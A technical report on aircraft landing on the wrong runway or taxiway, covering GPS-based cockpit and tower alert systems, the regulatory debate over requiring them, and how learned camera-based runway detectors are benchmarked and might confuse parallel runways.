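Cropping the image to the line improves the classifier but removes other evidence, such as signs and the width of the pavement. Using that evidence would require a different network. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tested one that classifies objects filmed from taxiing Airbus aircraft. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85%) correctly. The images were grayscale, so a network like it could distinguish yellow paint from white only by brightness.

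Only the position check works in all three cases, and a camera can in principle supply the position too. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) presents a method that builds a three-dimensional model from a series of ground-level pictures and matches it to a satellite image. The researchers developed it with 142 iPhone pictures of a football field, chosen because it is flat and has regular markings like an airfield. However, a single football field does not test whether the method can distinguish between parallel strips like those the crews at Taipei and Orlando confused.

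## Cockpit and tower alerts for wrong-surface approaches

Several systems already check an aircraft's position against a map. Some alert the pilots and others the controllers. None uses a camera, so they don't depend on how the pavement or lights look.

| System | Who gets the alert | Inputs | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS) and SmartRunway | Pilots | GPS position, runway database | Aircraft is low and not lined up with a runway | On thousands of aircraft |
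| Surface Alerts (SURF-A) | Pilots | GPS position, airport map, positions broadcast by other traffic | Collision course with traffic on a runway | Awaiting certification in July 2026 |
| ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction (ATAP) | Controllers | Surface radar and other sensors | Aircraft is lined up with a taxiway | 43 US airports |
| Approach Runway Verification (ARV) | Controllers | Aircraft tracks, airport layout and arrival routes | Aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway, a closed runway, a taxiway or the wrong airport | Dozens of US airports |

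### Matching a position to a runway

RAAS, which the manufacturer Honeywell introduced in 2004, is software that runs on the computer that warns pilots about terrain. SmartRunway is a later, extended version. Honeywell's *Product Description SmartRunway/SmartLanding Functions of the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System* (2010) explains the principle, which works roughly like this on an approach:

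1. A GPS receiver gives the aircraft's position, and other sensors give its height and speed.
2. The software looks up the airport's runways in its database.
3. It tests whether the aircraft is lined up with one of them. The test has to consider both the sideways distance from the runway's extended centreline and the direction of flight, because an aircraft may cross the centreline without being about to land there.
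4. If a runway matches, a voice names it, as in "Approaching Runway 25L". If none matches and the aircraft is low, the taxiway landing alert sounds.

Garmin's *Taxiway Landing* (2026), from the manual for a competing product, gives exact conditions for step 4. The aircraft must be on final approach, less than 250 feet (76 metres) above the ground, within 1 nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) of the runway threshold and not aligned with a runway.

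The logic does not require a map of the taxiways because it treats any surface other than a listed runway as wrong. In principle, it could therefore detect an approach to a road, but only within a set distance of the runway. At Adelaide, Dublin, Kansas City and Jaipur, the aircraft reached their lowest points 1.1 to 1.5 nautical miles from the runway, too far away to trigger an alert with Garmin's limits.

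It would also be silent if the aircraft lined up with the wrong runway. At Delhi, RAAS could have announced runway 29R, but the crew would have had to notice that the letter was wrong. At Wichita, it could have announced runway 18 to a crew expecting 19L. These announcements are useful evidence, but a pilot who hears one on every flight may stop listening closely.

A more direct check compares the runway ahead with the one in the flight computer. CAST, a US safety group with members from industry and government, lists alerts for lining up with a runway that the crew has not programmed. These alerts can fail when the runway changes late in the approach. The crew of Delta 60 at Atlanta landed 100 seconds after accepting a new runway. If a crew in that position did not update the computer, the alert would sound on a correct approach to the new runway but not if the aircraft went back to the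 old one.

The same position check works on the ground. According to SKYbrary's *Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS)*, the software warns "On Taxiway" if the aircraft exceeds 40 knots on a taxiway. The Southwest aircraft at Orlando reached 66 knots. At Lexington and Taipei, the aircraft were on runways, so the routine message naming the runway would have been the useful one.

### Offset, error and time at Atlanta

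Taxiway M at Atlanta is a hard case because it is close to the runway. The edges of the two surfaces are 200 feet (61 metres) apart, and adding half the width of each puts the centrelines about 95 metres apart. If the GPS position is accurate to within 10 metres, this offset is more than nine times the error.

If the software puts its boundary halfway between the centrelines, an aircraft approaching the runway could drift about 38 metres to the side before a 10-metre GPS error could cause a false alarm. A drift that large would already take the aircraft past the runway's edge, so position error is not the main difficulty close to the ground.

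Further out, it is hard to predict which surface the aircraft will land on. From 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) away, the directions to the runway and the taxiway differ by only about 1 degree. An aircraft exactly on the runway's extended centreline may still be heading for the taxiway, and one off to the side may be about to correct. Alerting earlier therefore gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms.

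With Garmin's limits, an airliner descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots would get the alert about 20 seconds before touchdown. If the pilots took 5 seconds to react, the airliner would be at about 190 feet (58 metres) when they responded. Air Canada 759 lost another 26 feet (8 metres) after its crew added power, and Delta 2196 lost about 70 feet (21 metres) after the captain called for a go-around. Similar losses would put the airliner's lowest point between 120 and 160 feet (37 and 49 metres), well above the 55-foot (17-metre) tail of a waiting A340.

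The margin at San Francisco would have been similar. Interpolating between the recorded heights puts Air Canada 759 at 250 feet at about 23:55:51, 12 seconds before it passed over the first airliner and 14 seconds before its crew added power.

### When the database is wrong

A position check can give wrong results if its list of runways is out of date. When Seattle-Tacoma opened its third runway in 2008, the old 16R became 16C. A check using the old list would have announced the centre runway as 16R and treated a correct approach to the new runway as an approach to a non-runway surface.

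Temporary closures are a different problem because a closed runway normally stays in the database. If Air Canada 759 had lined up with the closed, dark runway 28L, a system without closure information would have accepted it as a runway.

The alerts a crew receives also depend on the operator, because airlines enable each RAAS function separately, according to Honeywell's product description. A feature table in Honeywell Aerospace's *Runway Awareness and Advisory System* lists the taxiway landing alert for RAAS and SmartRunway but not for SmartLanding, a related product focused on preventing overruns. Kress (2026), in *Honeywell Aerospace runway safety technology selected by Aeromexico for intended deployment*, says that more than 6,000 commercial aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet, have products from this family. Fewer have an active taxiway landing alert if some of these aircraft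 have only SmartLanding or their operators have left the function off.

### SURF-A and traffic on the runway

SURF-A, Honeywell's newest system, addresses a different danger, collisions with other traffic. Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Adds Critical Runway Safety Protection* explains that SURF-A compares the aircraft's position, speed and direction with those of other traffic. It gets the other positions from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft and some vehicles broadcast their locations. According to Kress, it warns pilots about 30 and 15 seconds before a predicted collision.

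SURF-A could have helped at Nice, where another aircraft was waiting on the wrong runway. The first warning would have come about 10 seconds before the controller last mentioned the correct runway. But SURF-A would not warn a crew approaching an empty wrong runway. It may not have helped at San Francisco either, because the four airliners there were on a taxiway and Honeywell describes alerts for traffic on runways. In 2024 the NTSB asked for cockpit alerts that cover traffic on both runways and taxiways.

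SURF-A has taken longer to reach service than Honeywell hoped. Aviation Week's *Honeywell Surf-A Retrofits Could Reduce Runway Collision Risk* gives early 2026 as the target for certification. By July 2026, the company expected certification on several Boeing models to begin in the fourth quarter and continue into 2027. Aeromexico plans to install the system on more than 100 Boeing 737s.

SURF-A cannot detect traffic that does not broadcast its position, so both sides of a possible collision need suitable equipment. Daleo (2026) reports in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* that Phoenix plans to study the system in airport vehicles. The plan follows the deaths of two pilots in March 2026, when an Air Canada regional jet and a fire truck collided at New York's LaGuardia Airport.

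### Predicting taxiway landings from the tower

Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X) combines radar with other sensors to show controllers the aircraft and vehicles on and near an airport. Before the FAA extended the system, the absence of an alarm could wrongly suggest to controllers that a landing was safe, as it did when Delta 60 approached the taxiway at Atlanta. Rosenkrans quotes the NTSB as saying that the display and the unclear view from the tower gave "a false confidence" that the aircraft was lined up with the runway.

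ATAP adds taxiways to the software's predictions. According to FAASTeam's *New HNL ASDE-X Function 15 DEC 2020* (2020), ATAP at Honolulu sounds an alert if an arriving aircraft at or below 3,000 feet (914 metres) stays lined up with a protected taxiway for at least 20 seconds. The controller must then order a go-around.

The warning time depends mostly on when the aircraft lines up. An airliner that lines up with a taxiway 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) from touchdown is about 103 seconds from landing, so an alert 20 seconds later leaves 83 seconds. Continental 1883 settled on its final heading at Newark only 41 seconds before touchdown, so the same alert would have given the controller 21 seconds at most. At San Francisco, about 10 seconds passed between the waiting captain's radio call and the controller's order to go around. A similar delay at Newark would have left the crew about 11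 seconds.

A tower alert can give pilots much more time than a cockpit alert when they line up with the wrong surface early in the approach. When they do so late, a cockpit alert may be better because no controller has to relay it.

ATAP first went into service at Seattle-Tacoma in 2018. AIN (2023) reports that the FAA had completed the upgrade at 43 airports by March 2023 and that the system had prevented more than 50 attempted taxiway landings. Axios' *Safer landings at San Francisco International Airport* (2023) says more cautiously that it "helped prevent" them. The caution is justified because some crews would have noticed the mistake themselves. Of the eight crews known to have lined up with the taxiway at Seattle between 1999 and 2005, only three landed on it. At that rate, 50 alerts would have prevented about 19 landings. The true number could be higher because the 20-second rule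 leaves out crews that correct themselves quickly.

There seems to be no published national count of false alarms. The Honolulu notice predicted some false alarms for helicopters, whose pilots may line up with a taxiway without intending to land on it. An alert at Honolulu requires a go-around, even for a medical helicopter carrying a critically ill patient.

At San Francisco, the FAA also extended the system's coverage to the taxiway approach, closing the 12-second gap in the display. In its 2020 letter to Congress, the FAA mentioned two similar misalignments there since the changes, both of which controllers noticed and corrected. It did not say whether an alert helped them.

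### Extending the check to wrong runways and airports

Unlike ATAP, ARV also covers approaches to the wrong runway or airport. ARV tracks aircraft and alerts controllers when one strays from the defined approach course for a runway, according to the airline pilots' union (ALPA, 2024).

An airport may not get every type of alert. An FAA information sheet describes an airport with protection against approaches to closed runways, taxiways and wrong airports, but does not list wrong runways. The agency can adapt the alerts to each airport's layout and arrival routes. This is useful where parallel runways are close together, but it also means that we can't tell which mistakes ARV can detect at an airport just from knowing that the airport has it.

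ARV was at 13 airports by March 2024. SKYbrary's *Approach Runway Verification (ARV)*, in a version available in September 2026, says it is at dozens. Unlike the Honolulu rule for ATAP, the FAA's order lets controllers evaluate an ARV alert before acting. This should reduce unnecessary go-arounds, but the evaluation takes time, and a busy controller could dismiss a real warning. No national record of ARV's saves or false alarms seems to be public, so its performance is harder to judge than ATAP's.

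In September 2026, the US Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to expand surface safety technology to more airports (Daleo, 2026, *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee*).

### The dispute over requiring cockpit alerts

After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB called for cockpit alerts to be compulsory on aeroplanes landing at the main airports in Class B and Class C airspace, the controlled areas around large and medium-sized US airports. The requirement for wrong-runway alerts would not apply until manufacturers had developed the technology.

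In its 2020 letter, the FAA called the available advisory systems "extremely cost-prohibitive". It predicted that runway awareness systems, along with several other safety measures, would reduce wrong-surface landings by 7% in general aviation and 6% in commercial aviation. At those rates, the 263 approach and landing events a year in the GAJSC figures would fall by about 18. The FAA did not explain the estimate in the letter. It seems low for equipment that directly detects the error, though many small aircraft would not have that equipment.

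The letter also says that 89% of US airlines had authorisation to use runway awareness and advisory systems. The FAA counts tablet apps among these systems, so this does not mean that 89% of airliners had alerts. A tablet can show the aircraft on an airport map, but the pilot has to look at it.

In September 2023 the FAA asked the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee how to require cockpit alerts. The committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024) recommended requiring them on large airliners built after a date that it did not specify. Members could not agree on a requirement for existing aircraft, although the NTSB and some members supported one. At that point, the NTSB's two recommendations on cockpit alerts were still open, but it had closed its recommendation on tower alerts.

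The objection to retrofitting is strongest for older aircraft. The committee noted that some have outdated electronics and too little service life left to justify the expense. But RAAS can be added as a software upgrade to aircraft that already have a suitable warning computer, and Southwest installed SmartRunway and SmartLanding on more than 700 aircraft in 2025. The cost therefore seems unlikely to be prohibitive for every airline.

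False alarms are a more general problem. If one landing in 95,000 involves a wrong-surface event and the system sounds falsely on one normal landing in 10,000, pilots will hear more than nine false alarms for every real one. Each false alarm makes pilots more tempted to ignore the next alert. The committee also discussed the volume, timing and wording of alerts, and wanted airlines to be able to adjust them to their own operations.

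The committee concentrated on airlines and suggested a separate group for general aviation. The focus on airlines leaves out most wrong-surface events, although each airline event puts far more people at risk.

### Jamming, spoofing and shared failures

A GPS position check is valuable even if it is imperfect, because it and the pilot fail for different reasons. Glare, worn paint and a bright taxiway do not affect a GPS position, and a wrong database does not affect what a pilot sees. If one crew in 95,000 chose the wrong surface and the check independently missed one such error in 50, both would fail about once in 4.75 million landings.

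That calculation assumes independent failures, but some causes affect both. A late runway change can confuse the crew and leave the old runway in the flight computer. A runway closure can disrupt the expected pattern of lights and also be missing from the database. Even a correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. At Seattle in 2015, the first officer noticed that his instruments disagreed with the view outside but did not pursue the discrepancy.

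Radio interference can disable the position check. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the system may lose its position and give no alert. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones. If spoofing moved the apparent position many kilometres away, a system with Garmin's limits would find no runway threshold within a nautical mile and give no alert. At Atlanta, a shift of only 95 metres in the right direction would be more deceptive, because an aircraft approaching taxiway M would appear to be lined up with the runway, but an attacker would need much more precise control to produce it.

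The committee warned in 2024 that runway alerts depend heavily on GPS. A government watchdog later found that the FAA had not completed its risk assessments for jamming and spoofing and could not detect all such radio threats in real time (Reuters, *US report says FAA must better address threats to aircraft communication*, 2026).

Ground radar offers some protection against spoofing because it measures the aircraft's position without using the aircraft's GPS, whereas ADS-B broadcasts the false position from the spoofed aircraft. If a camera landing system uses GPS and a runway database to decide which runway is in the picture, a RAAS alert that relies on the same receiver and database cannot independently check that decision.

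## Learned detectors at airports with several runways

A camera system approaching San Francisco has to find the runways and then identify the one cleared for landing. Public benchmarks measure only how well learned detectors find runways. The most useful benchmark for large airports is LARD 2.0, which Bougacha and colleagues released in March 2026.

### From one runway to several

The first LARD dataset largely avoided the problem of choosing between runways. Ducoffe and colleagues allowed a second runway to be visible, but the aircraft could be in position to land on only one. Their training images cover 32 runways at 16 airports, and their synthetic test images cover 79 runways at 40 airports. That is almost exactly two per airport, the ratio expected if each airport had a single strip, counted once from each end. In images with only one strip, a detector that finds a runway has found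 the correct one.

Bougacha and colleagues say that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways.

The images come from three sources based on satellite pictures (Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). The researchers chose 30 random camera positions per runway and rendered the view from each one in all five sources, which should have produced about 147,000 images. They discarded about a quarter of these, for example because the runway markings were missing or the camera was inside a hill, and kept around 110,000. They reserved half of the airports for testing, so no test runway appears in the training images.

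### Two runways in one approach cone

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For LARD 2.0 it includes clear weather, a runway with threshold stripes and an aircraft inside the approach cone, which has these limits:

- The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the threshold.
- Seen from the threshold, it is no more than 3 degrees to either side of the extended centreline.
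- Its descent angle is between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, measured from a point 305 metres past the threshold.

The ODD also limits how far the aircraft may bank, pitch and point away from the runway heading. The labelling software checks each runway in the picture separately. It labels a runway In ODD if the aircraft is within all the limits for that runway, and Extended ODD if the aircraft exceeds a limit by no more than a factor of two. One picture can therefore contain several In ODD runways.

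Suppose two parallel runways are a distance *s* apart and their thresholds are level. If an aircraft is lined up with one of them at a distance *d*, the angle to the other is

*θ* = arctan(*s*/*d*).

At San Francisco, *s* is 750 feet (229 metres), so the other runway is 2.2 degrees off to the side at 6,000 metres. It stays within the 3-degree limit until the aircraft is about 4,360 metres away. The table gives the same calculation for three pairs of runways, treating all the thresholds as level.

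| Runways | Distance between centrelines | Angle to the other runway at 6,000 m | Distance at which the angle reaches 3° | Distance at which the angle reaches 6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco 28L and 28R | 229 m | 2.2° | 4,360 m | 2,170 m |
| Seattle-Tacoma 16L and 16C | 244 m | 2.3° | 4,650 m | 2,320 m |
| Nice 04L and 04R | 309.5 m | Just under 3° | 5,910 m | 2,940 m |

At 6,000 metres, the San Francisco runways would be about 34 pixels apart in the benchmark's images, and each would be about 9 pixels wide. A good detector should separate them easily. Both runways are In ODD for the first 1,640 metres of the approach, or about 23 seconds for an airliner, and a perfect detector would return both. That output would not show which runway the aircraft is cleared for. If the controller changed the clearance from 28R to 28L, the image, the labels and the detector's score would not change.

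Closer in, the runway to the side becomes Extended ODD and then, inside about 2,170 metres, loses its label. The runway straight ahead keeps its In ODD label, but that only means the aircraft is lined up with it. The wrong runway would get the same label if the aircraft were lined up with that one instead.

Researchers could use the benchmark to test runway identification, because each scenario file names the runway that the simulated aircraft is approaching. They could treat that runway as the cleared one and count how often a complete system selects it. To include wrong-surface approaches, they would also have to name a different runway as the cleared one in some tests.

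### What the detection scores measure

Bougacha and colleagues trained two YOLOv8 detectors, which belong to a widely used family of fast object-detection networks. One was trained to find only In ODD runways, and the other to find both In ODD and Extended ODD runways. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP50), which counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box is at least 0.5.

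| Runways used in training | Boxes returned | mAP50 for In ODD runways | mAP50 for In ODD and Extended ODD runways | Extended mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD | 80,002 | 96.7% | 90.8% | 96.5% |
| In ODD and Extended ODD | 100,504 | 87.0% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

Each detector does best on the task it was trained for. When scored on In ODD runways alone, the detector with the broader training loses almost ten points, largely because every Extended ODD runway it finds counts as a false positive.

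The extended score, e-mAP, removes most of that penalty. It always includes the In ODD runways, then adds whichever set of Extended ODD runways gives the detector its best result. A detector therefore gains from finding a runway near the edge of the cone but loses little by missing it. The extended score should never be lower than the ordinary score for In ODD runways, because the added set can be empty. For the detector with the narrower training, however, the published extended score is slightly lower, 96.5% against 96.7%, so the software probably only approximates the search for the best set.

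That detector also found 4,632 of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways, or 57%, although its training never rewarded it for finding them. The other detector found 95%. Restricting the training labels therefore did not reliably teach the network to ignore runways outside the cone.

Scores averaged over stricter overlap requirements are much lower, between 63% and 70%, partly because distant runways are so small. Shifting a box 7 pixels wide sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75.

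The number of boxes matters more for wrong-surface events. The test images contain 61,788 labelled runways. At least 18,214 (23%) of the boxes from the detector with the narrower training match no labelled runway, as do at least 38,716 (39%) of the other detector's boxes. These minimums assume that each detector found every labelled runway. The unmatched boxes could be duplicates, real runways too far outside the cone to have a label, taxiways or roads. Bougacha and colleagues give no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell how often either detector mistook a taxiway for a runway.

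The high mAP50 scores imply that most of the surplus boxes had lower confidence than the correct ones. If the counts include boxes with very low confidence, a reasonable confidence threshold would remove many of the surplus boxes. But the researchers define their scores using only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, and if the counts do the same, the surplus is a real problem. Counting the taxiway errors would require labels for taxiways, and probably more pictures with a prominent taxiway.

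### Different image sources, night and weather

To test how much the image source matters, Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 detectors of a newer type, YOLO11. Five were trained on one source each, five on four sources, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average result, and Google Earth Studio was the best single source. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others, probably because it had learned features of that simulator's graphics. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked fairly well on each other's images, which look similar.

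A high score on one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform elsewhere. The five-source detector's results are stronger evidence, but its test images are all synthetic too, so the benchmark does not measure how much worse it would perform on images from a real camera.

LARD 2.0 also omits night and bad weather, because some of its sources cannot simulate them and the researchers wanted comparable images from all five. The benchmark's results therefore do not apply to the night events at San Francisco, Philadelphia, Newark and Atlanta, and they do not apply directly to Seattle's wet pavement under a low sun.

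Airbus has private datasets that fill some of these gaps. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million real images, some taken at night, with up to three runways in each. The network failed on several images from a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect those failures. A later stage that relied on those estimates might give a bad measurement too much weight.

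In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained a network on 6,730 real images from 95 airports, with an average of 1.49 labelled runways per image. The network finds the four edges and the centreline of each runway. In one picture of San Francisco, it correctly marks all five lines on both parallel runways. The network distinguishes the left edge of a runway from the right edge, but not 28L from 28R. They also show a general-purpose line detector, trained on the same images, marking a taxiway with strong straight lines. This illustrates the confusion, but one picture is weak evidence of how often it happens.

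### Ways to choose the cleared runway

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network on LARD 2.0 to find the corners of one runway per image. About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways. Without more information, they write, the network would face "the impossible task of guessing" which runway they meant.

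They solved this by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the picture, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. With the square, the network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. The choice of runway came from outside the scene, just as the pilot or flight computer would have to supply it in an aircraft. But the square specifies only "left", "right" or "centre", so the network still has to identify which strip that is.

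#### Confidence and alignment

The simplest rule for choosing among several detected runways is to take the box with the highest confidence. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use this rule in a research system, then calculate the aircraft's position from the known coordinates of the target runway. But the confidence score reflects how strongly the network classifies an object as a runway, regardless of which runway the aircraft is cleared to land on.

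Suppose an aircraft is cleared to land on 28R but is lined up with 28L, and the detector gives 28L a confidence of 0.95 and 28R 0.93. The software takes the corners of 28L and pairs them with the coordinates of 28R. If the runways have the same dimensions, the calculated position is 229 metres to the right of the true one, on the centreline of 28R, so the system would report a perfect approach to the cleared runway while the aircraft descended toward 28L.

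Theau and Ducoffe point out that a small change in the image can also change which box the detector selects. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that this does not happen. Their tests count a position error as critical only if it exceeds 1,000 metres, so a switch between the San Francisco parallels would not count as critical.

Another rule is to choose the runway the aircraft is lined up with. This would work on nearly every normal approach, so it could test very well, but it would fail whenever the aircraft was lined up with the wrong runway.

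#### Position and a runway database

A better method starts from an approximate position:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position and orientation from other sensors.
2. It calculates where each runway in its database should appear in the picture.
3. It matches each detected runway to the nearest predicted one, which gives the box a name.
4. It selects the box whose name matches the clearance.

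Matching detected runways to their predicted positions can work from 6 kilometres away, and the aircraft's position does not have to be very accurate. For parallels 229 metres apart, the match should be correct if the sideways error is less than half that distance, about 114 metres. The heading also has to be accurate, because at 6,000 metres an error of 1.1 degrees would move the predicted runways halfway toward their neighbours. Even with that error, the software can match the runways as a pair if the detector finds both, but a single box would be ambiguous.

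Klushyn and colleagues match detected runway corners to coordinates from aeronautical databases. Their system is attractive partly because the camera measurement does not depend directly on GPS. Airbus has presented its Vision Landing Application as an additional source of position information, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*. But a system like this loses part of its independence from GPS if it uses GPS to identify which runway is which.

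The aircraft is again lined up with 28L, this time with a false GPS position 229 metres to the right. The software predicts that 28R will be straight ahead, so it labels the runway it detects there 28R. The camera calculation then puts the aircraft on the centreline of 28R and appears to confirm the false GPS position. The best clue to the error would be the real 28R, off to the right where the database has no runway, but software that ignored unmatched boxes would miss it.

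Inertial sensors, which track position from the aircraft's own movements, are immune to radio interference. However, they typically drift by around a nautical mile an hour, so without GPS the error could reach the 114-metre margin in about four minutes. Like the cockpit alerts, the method also fails if the database is out of date or if nobody enters a late runway change.

#### The painted number

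Reading the runway's name from the pavement would provide a check that depends on neither GPS nor the order of the runways. But the letter that distinguishes parallel runways is only about 4 pixels tall at the benchmark's closest distance, 280 metres before the threshold. An airliner covers that distance in about four seconds.

Even with a zoom lens or a sharper camera, the name painted on the runway works better for a final check than for choosing a runway at the start of the approach.

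#### Left-right order

If the detector returns two boxes, the software can call the left one 28L and the right one 28R. This doesn't require an accurate position, but it requires a complete and correct set of boxes. If a detector finds each runway in 97% of pictures, and its misses are independent, it will find only one of the two in about 6% of pictures, and the software cannot use left-to-right order to identify a single box.

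Closing one of the parallel runways can cause the same problem for much longer. If the closed runway is dark or covered by construction work, the detector may miss it in every picture. If the software still expects two runways, it could reject the result when the detector finds only one. But if the detector also draws a box around a taxiway to the right of 28R, the software again has two boxes. It would then label 28R as 28L and the taxiway as 28R, the same mistake that the Air Canada captain made at San Francisco.

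Telling the software that 28L is closed helps only if the detector no longer draws a box around it. By day, a closed runway may still look like a runway and get a box. If the software treats the leftmost box as 28R because 28L is closed, it will then choose 28L.

#### Tracking

Once a system has chosen a runway, it can track that runway from one image to the next. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a Daedalean system that includes tracking. Daedalean tested it on 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present.

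Tracking would prevent the sudden jumps that can occur when software chooses the highest-confidence box again in every image. However, it would also keep a wrong initial choice. If the system loses the runway in haze, it has to choose again, and after a sidestep it has to stop tracking the old runway.

Klushyn and colleagues chose not to use tracking because it would link the errors in successive measurements, and their method for combining camera measurements with data from other sensors assumes those errors are independent. This is a sound reason to keep tracking out of the position measurement, but a separate part of the system could still check that the detected runway was the same one as before.

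### When the assumed width is wrong

Choosing the wrong runway can also give the wrong distance. The earlier formula gives a runway's width in pixels as *p* = *fW*/*d*. If the software assumes a width *W*′ instead of the true width *W*, it calculates a distance of

*d*′ = *fW*′/*p* = *d* × *W*′/*W*.

If the software assumes that a runway 100 feet (30 metres) wide is 150 feet (46 metres) wide, it calculates a distance 1.5 times the true one. An aircraft 3,000 metres from the threshold would appear to be 4,500 metres away.

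According to Ducoffe and colleagues, Daedalean used the known width of the runway to make its position calculation less sensitive to small errors in the image. This helps because, according to Valentin and colleagues, corner errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

If the assumed width is 1.5 times the true width, however, the calculated height can be too large by the same factor. On a 3-degree descent to the threshold, an aircraft 3,000 metres away is about 157 metres up. The software would place it 236 metres up and 4,500 metres away, which is also on a 3-degree descent, so checking the descent angle would not reveal the error.

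The runway's length might reveal the error, but only weakly. Suppose the software is set for a runway 150 feet wide and 12,000 feet (3,658 metres) long, but the aircraft is approaching one with the dimensions of Jabara's, 100 by 6,101 feet (30 by 1,860 metres). From 3,000 metres away, the far end would appear only about 3 pixels from its expected position. The network that Valentin and colleagues trained had an average corner error of 4.4 pixels on its test images, so a mismatch this small could easily pass for ordinary error.

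A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, would be a much better check. Over level ground it would read 157 metres, 79 metres less than the camera's figure. But the check would not distinguish between two parallel runways of the same size, because the camera's figure would be correct for both.

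## What misled the crews and what may mislead a detector

Twelve of the cases described so far have enough detail to compare directly.

| Case | What misled the crew | Cues they could have used | What broke the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2017 | One parallel runway was dark, and the lights of waiting aircraft formed a line on the taxiway | Green centreline lights, narrow strip, no approach lights | Probably conspicuous cues near the seawall |
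| Philadelphia, 2018 | Runway lights at the same low setting as the taxiway's | Four aircraft on the taxiway | Unclear; the crew went around from 125 ft (38 m) |
| Seattle, February 2004 | Runway-shaped taxiway, wet pavement, glare | Yellow X, lighted X | Sight of the yellow X about a mile out |
| Seattle, 2015 | Glare, with the left runway in shadow | Localizer needle off to one side | Nothing before touchdown |
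| Newark, 2006 | PAPI between the runway and the taxiway | Colour of the lights, flashing threshold lights | Recognition after touchdown |
| Atlanta, 2009 | Taxiway lights more prominent than the runway's | Blue edge lights, from about 500 ft (150 m) down | Recognition seconds before touchdown, too late |
| Wichita, 2013 | Bright runway almost in line with the right one | Destination missing from the map, steep descent | A radio call after landing |
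| Rapid City, 2016 | Runway almost in line with the right one and closer | Very wide runway, distance, height | Recognition just before touchdown; the crew landed |
| Adelaide, 2000 | Lamps where the crew expected the runway | No PAPI, navigation display | The missing PAPI, then the display |
| Jaipur, 2016 | Road parallel to the runway, in haze | Localizer | Sight of the real runway and an automatic warning |
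| Lexington, 2006 | The wrong runway came first | Heading, signs, painted number | Nothing in time |
| Taipei, 2000 | Bright lights leading onto the wrong runway | Para-visual display, green centreline lights | Nothing in time |

Five of the twelve crews recovered in time. The crews at San Francisco, Seattle and Jaipur probably recovered because something new came into view. Only the Adelaide crew recovered because something was missing, and that was after the captain had asked specifically about the PAPI.

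Cues that had been present for longer helped less. Crews noticed several of them but found explanations, as with the green lights at Newark, the steep descent at Wichita and the unlit runway at Lexington. Selection may exaggerate this pattern, because a crew that takes such a cue seriously several kilometres out will usually correct the mistake, and nobody will investigate it.

### Expectation, fixation and fatigue

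*Flight Crew Expectation Bias* cites an NTSB finding that expectation bias arises automatically and is hard to overcome once established. GAJSC's *Incorrect Surfaces Study* lists it as a contributing factor, alongside distraction, unfamiliarity, high workload and complacency, but does not report how often each was present. The evidence for expectation bias therefore comes mainly from individual investigations, in which investigators infer pilots' beliefs from interviews and recordings.

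A crew that expects a runway can reasonably dismiss one cue that suggests a taxiway, but dismissing several such cues one at a time is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew starts out 99.9% sure that the strip ahead is the cleared runway, or odds of 999 to 1. The crew then notices something 50 times as likely on a taxiway as on a runway. The odds fall to about 20 to 1, so the strip is still 95% likely to be the runway. A second, independent cue of the same strength would cut the probability to about 29%.

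The captain at San Francisco had several odd cues, including the dimness of the surface he was approaching, but the NTSB notes that the lights on runway 28R also fitted his belief that 28R was 28L.

The controller also had expectations about the approach. According to extracts from the NTSB's full report reproduced in *Case Study Air Canada 759* (Albright, 2018), he checked his displays and looked along runway 28R again when the crew asked about the lights. He saw the aircraft's symbol just to the right of the runway centreline, which he said was normal for that approach.

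A controller's clearance can also lead a pilot to expect that a closed surface is open. ATSB's *PC-12 struck temporary light at night after clearance to enter closed taxiway* describes an aircraft at Adelaide that hit a light marking the closure. The airport's plan for the work did not set a minimum number of markers or lights, so the pilot may have had little visible evidence that the taxiway was closed.

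Fixation on the view outside stops a pilot from looking for other cues, whereas expectation bias affects how the pilot interprets a cue. The Branson crew stopped checking their maps once they thought they could see the airport. The first officer at Seattle in 2015 looked at the localizer but did not pursue what it showed. A more prominent display might have helped at Branson but probably not at Seattle.

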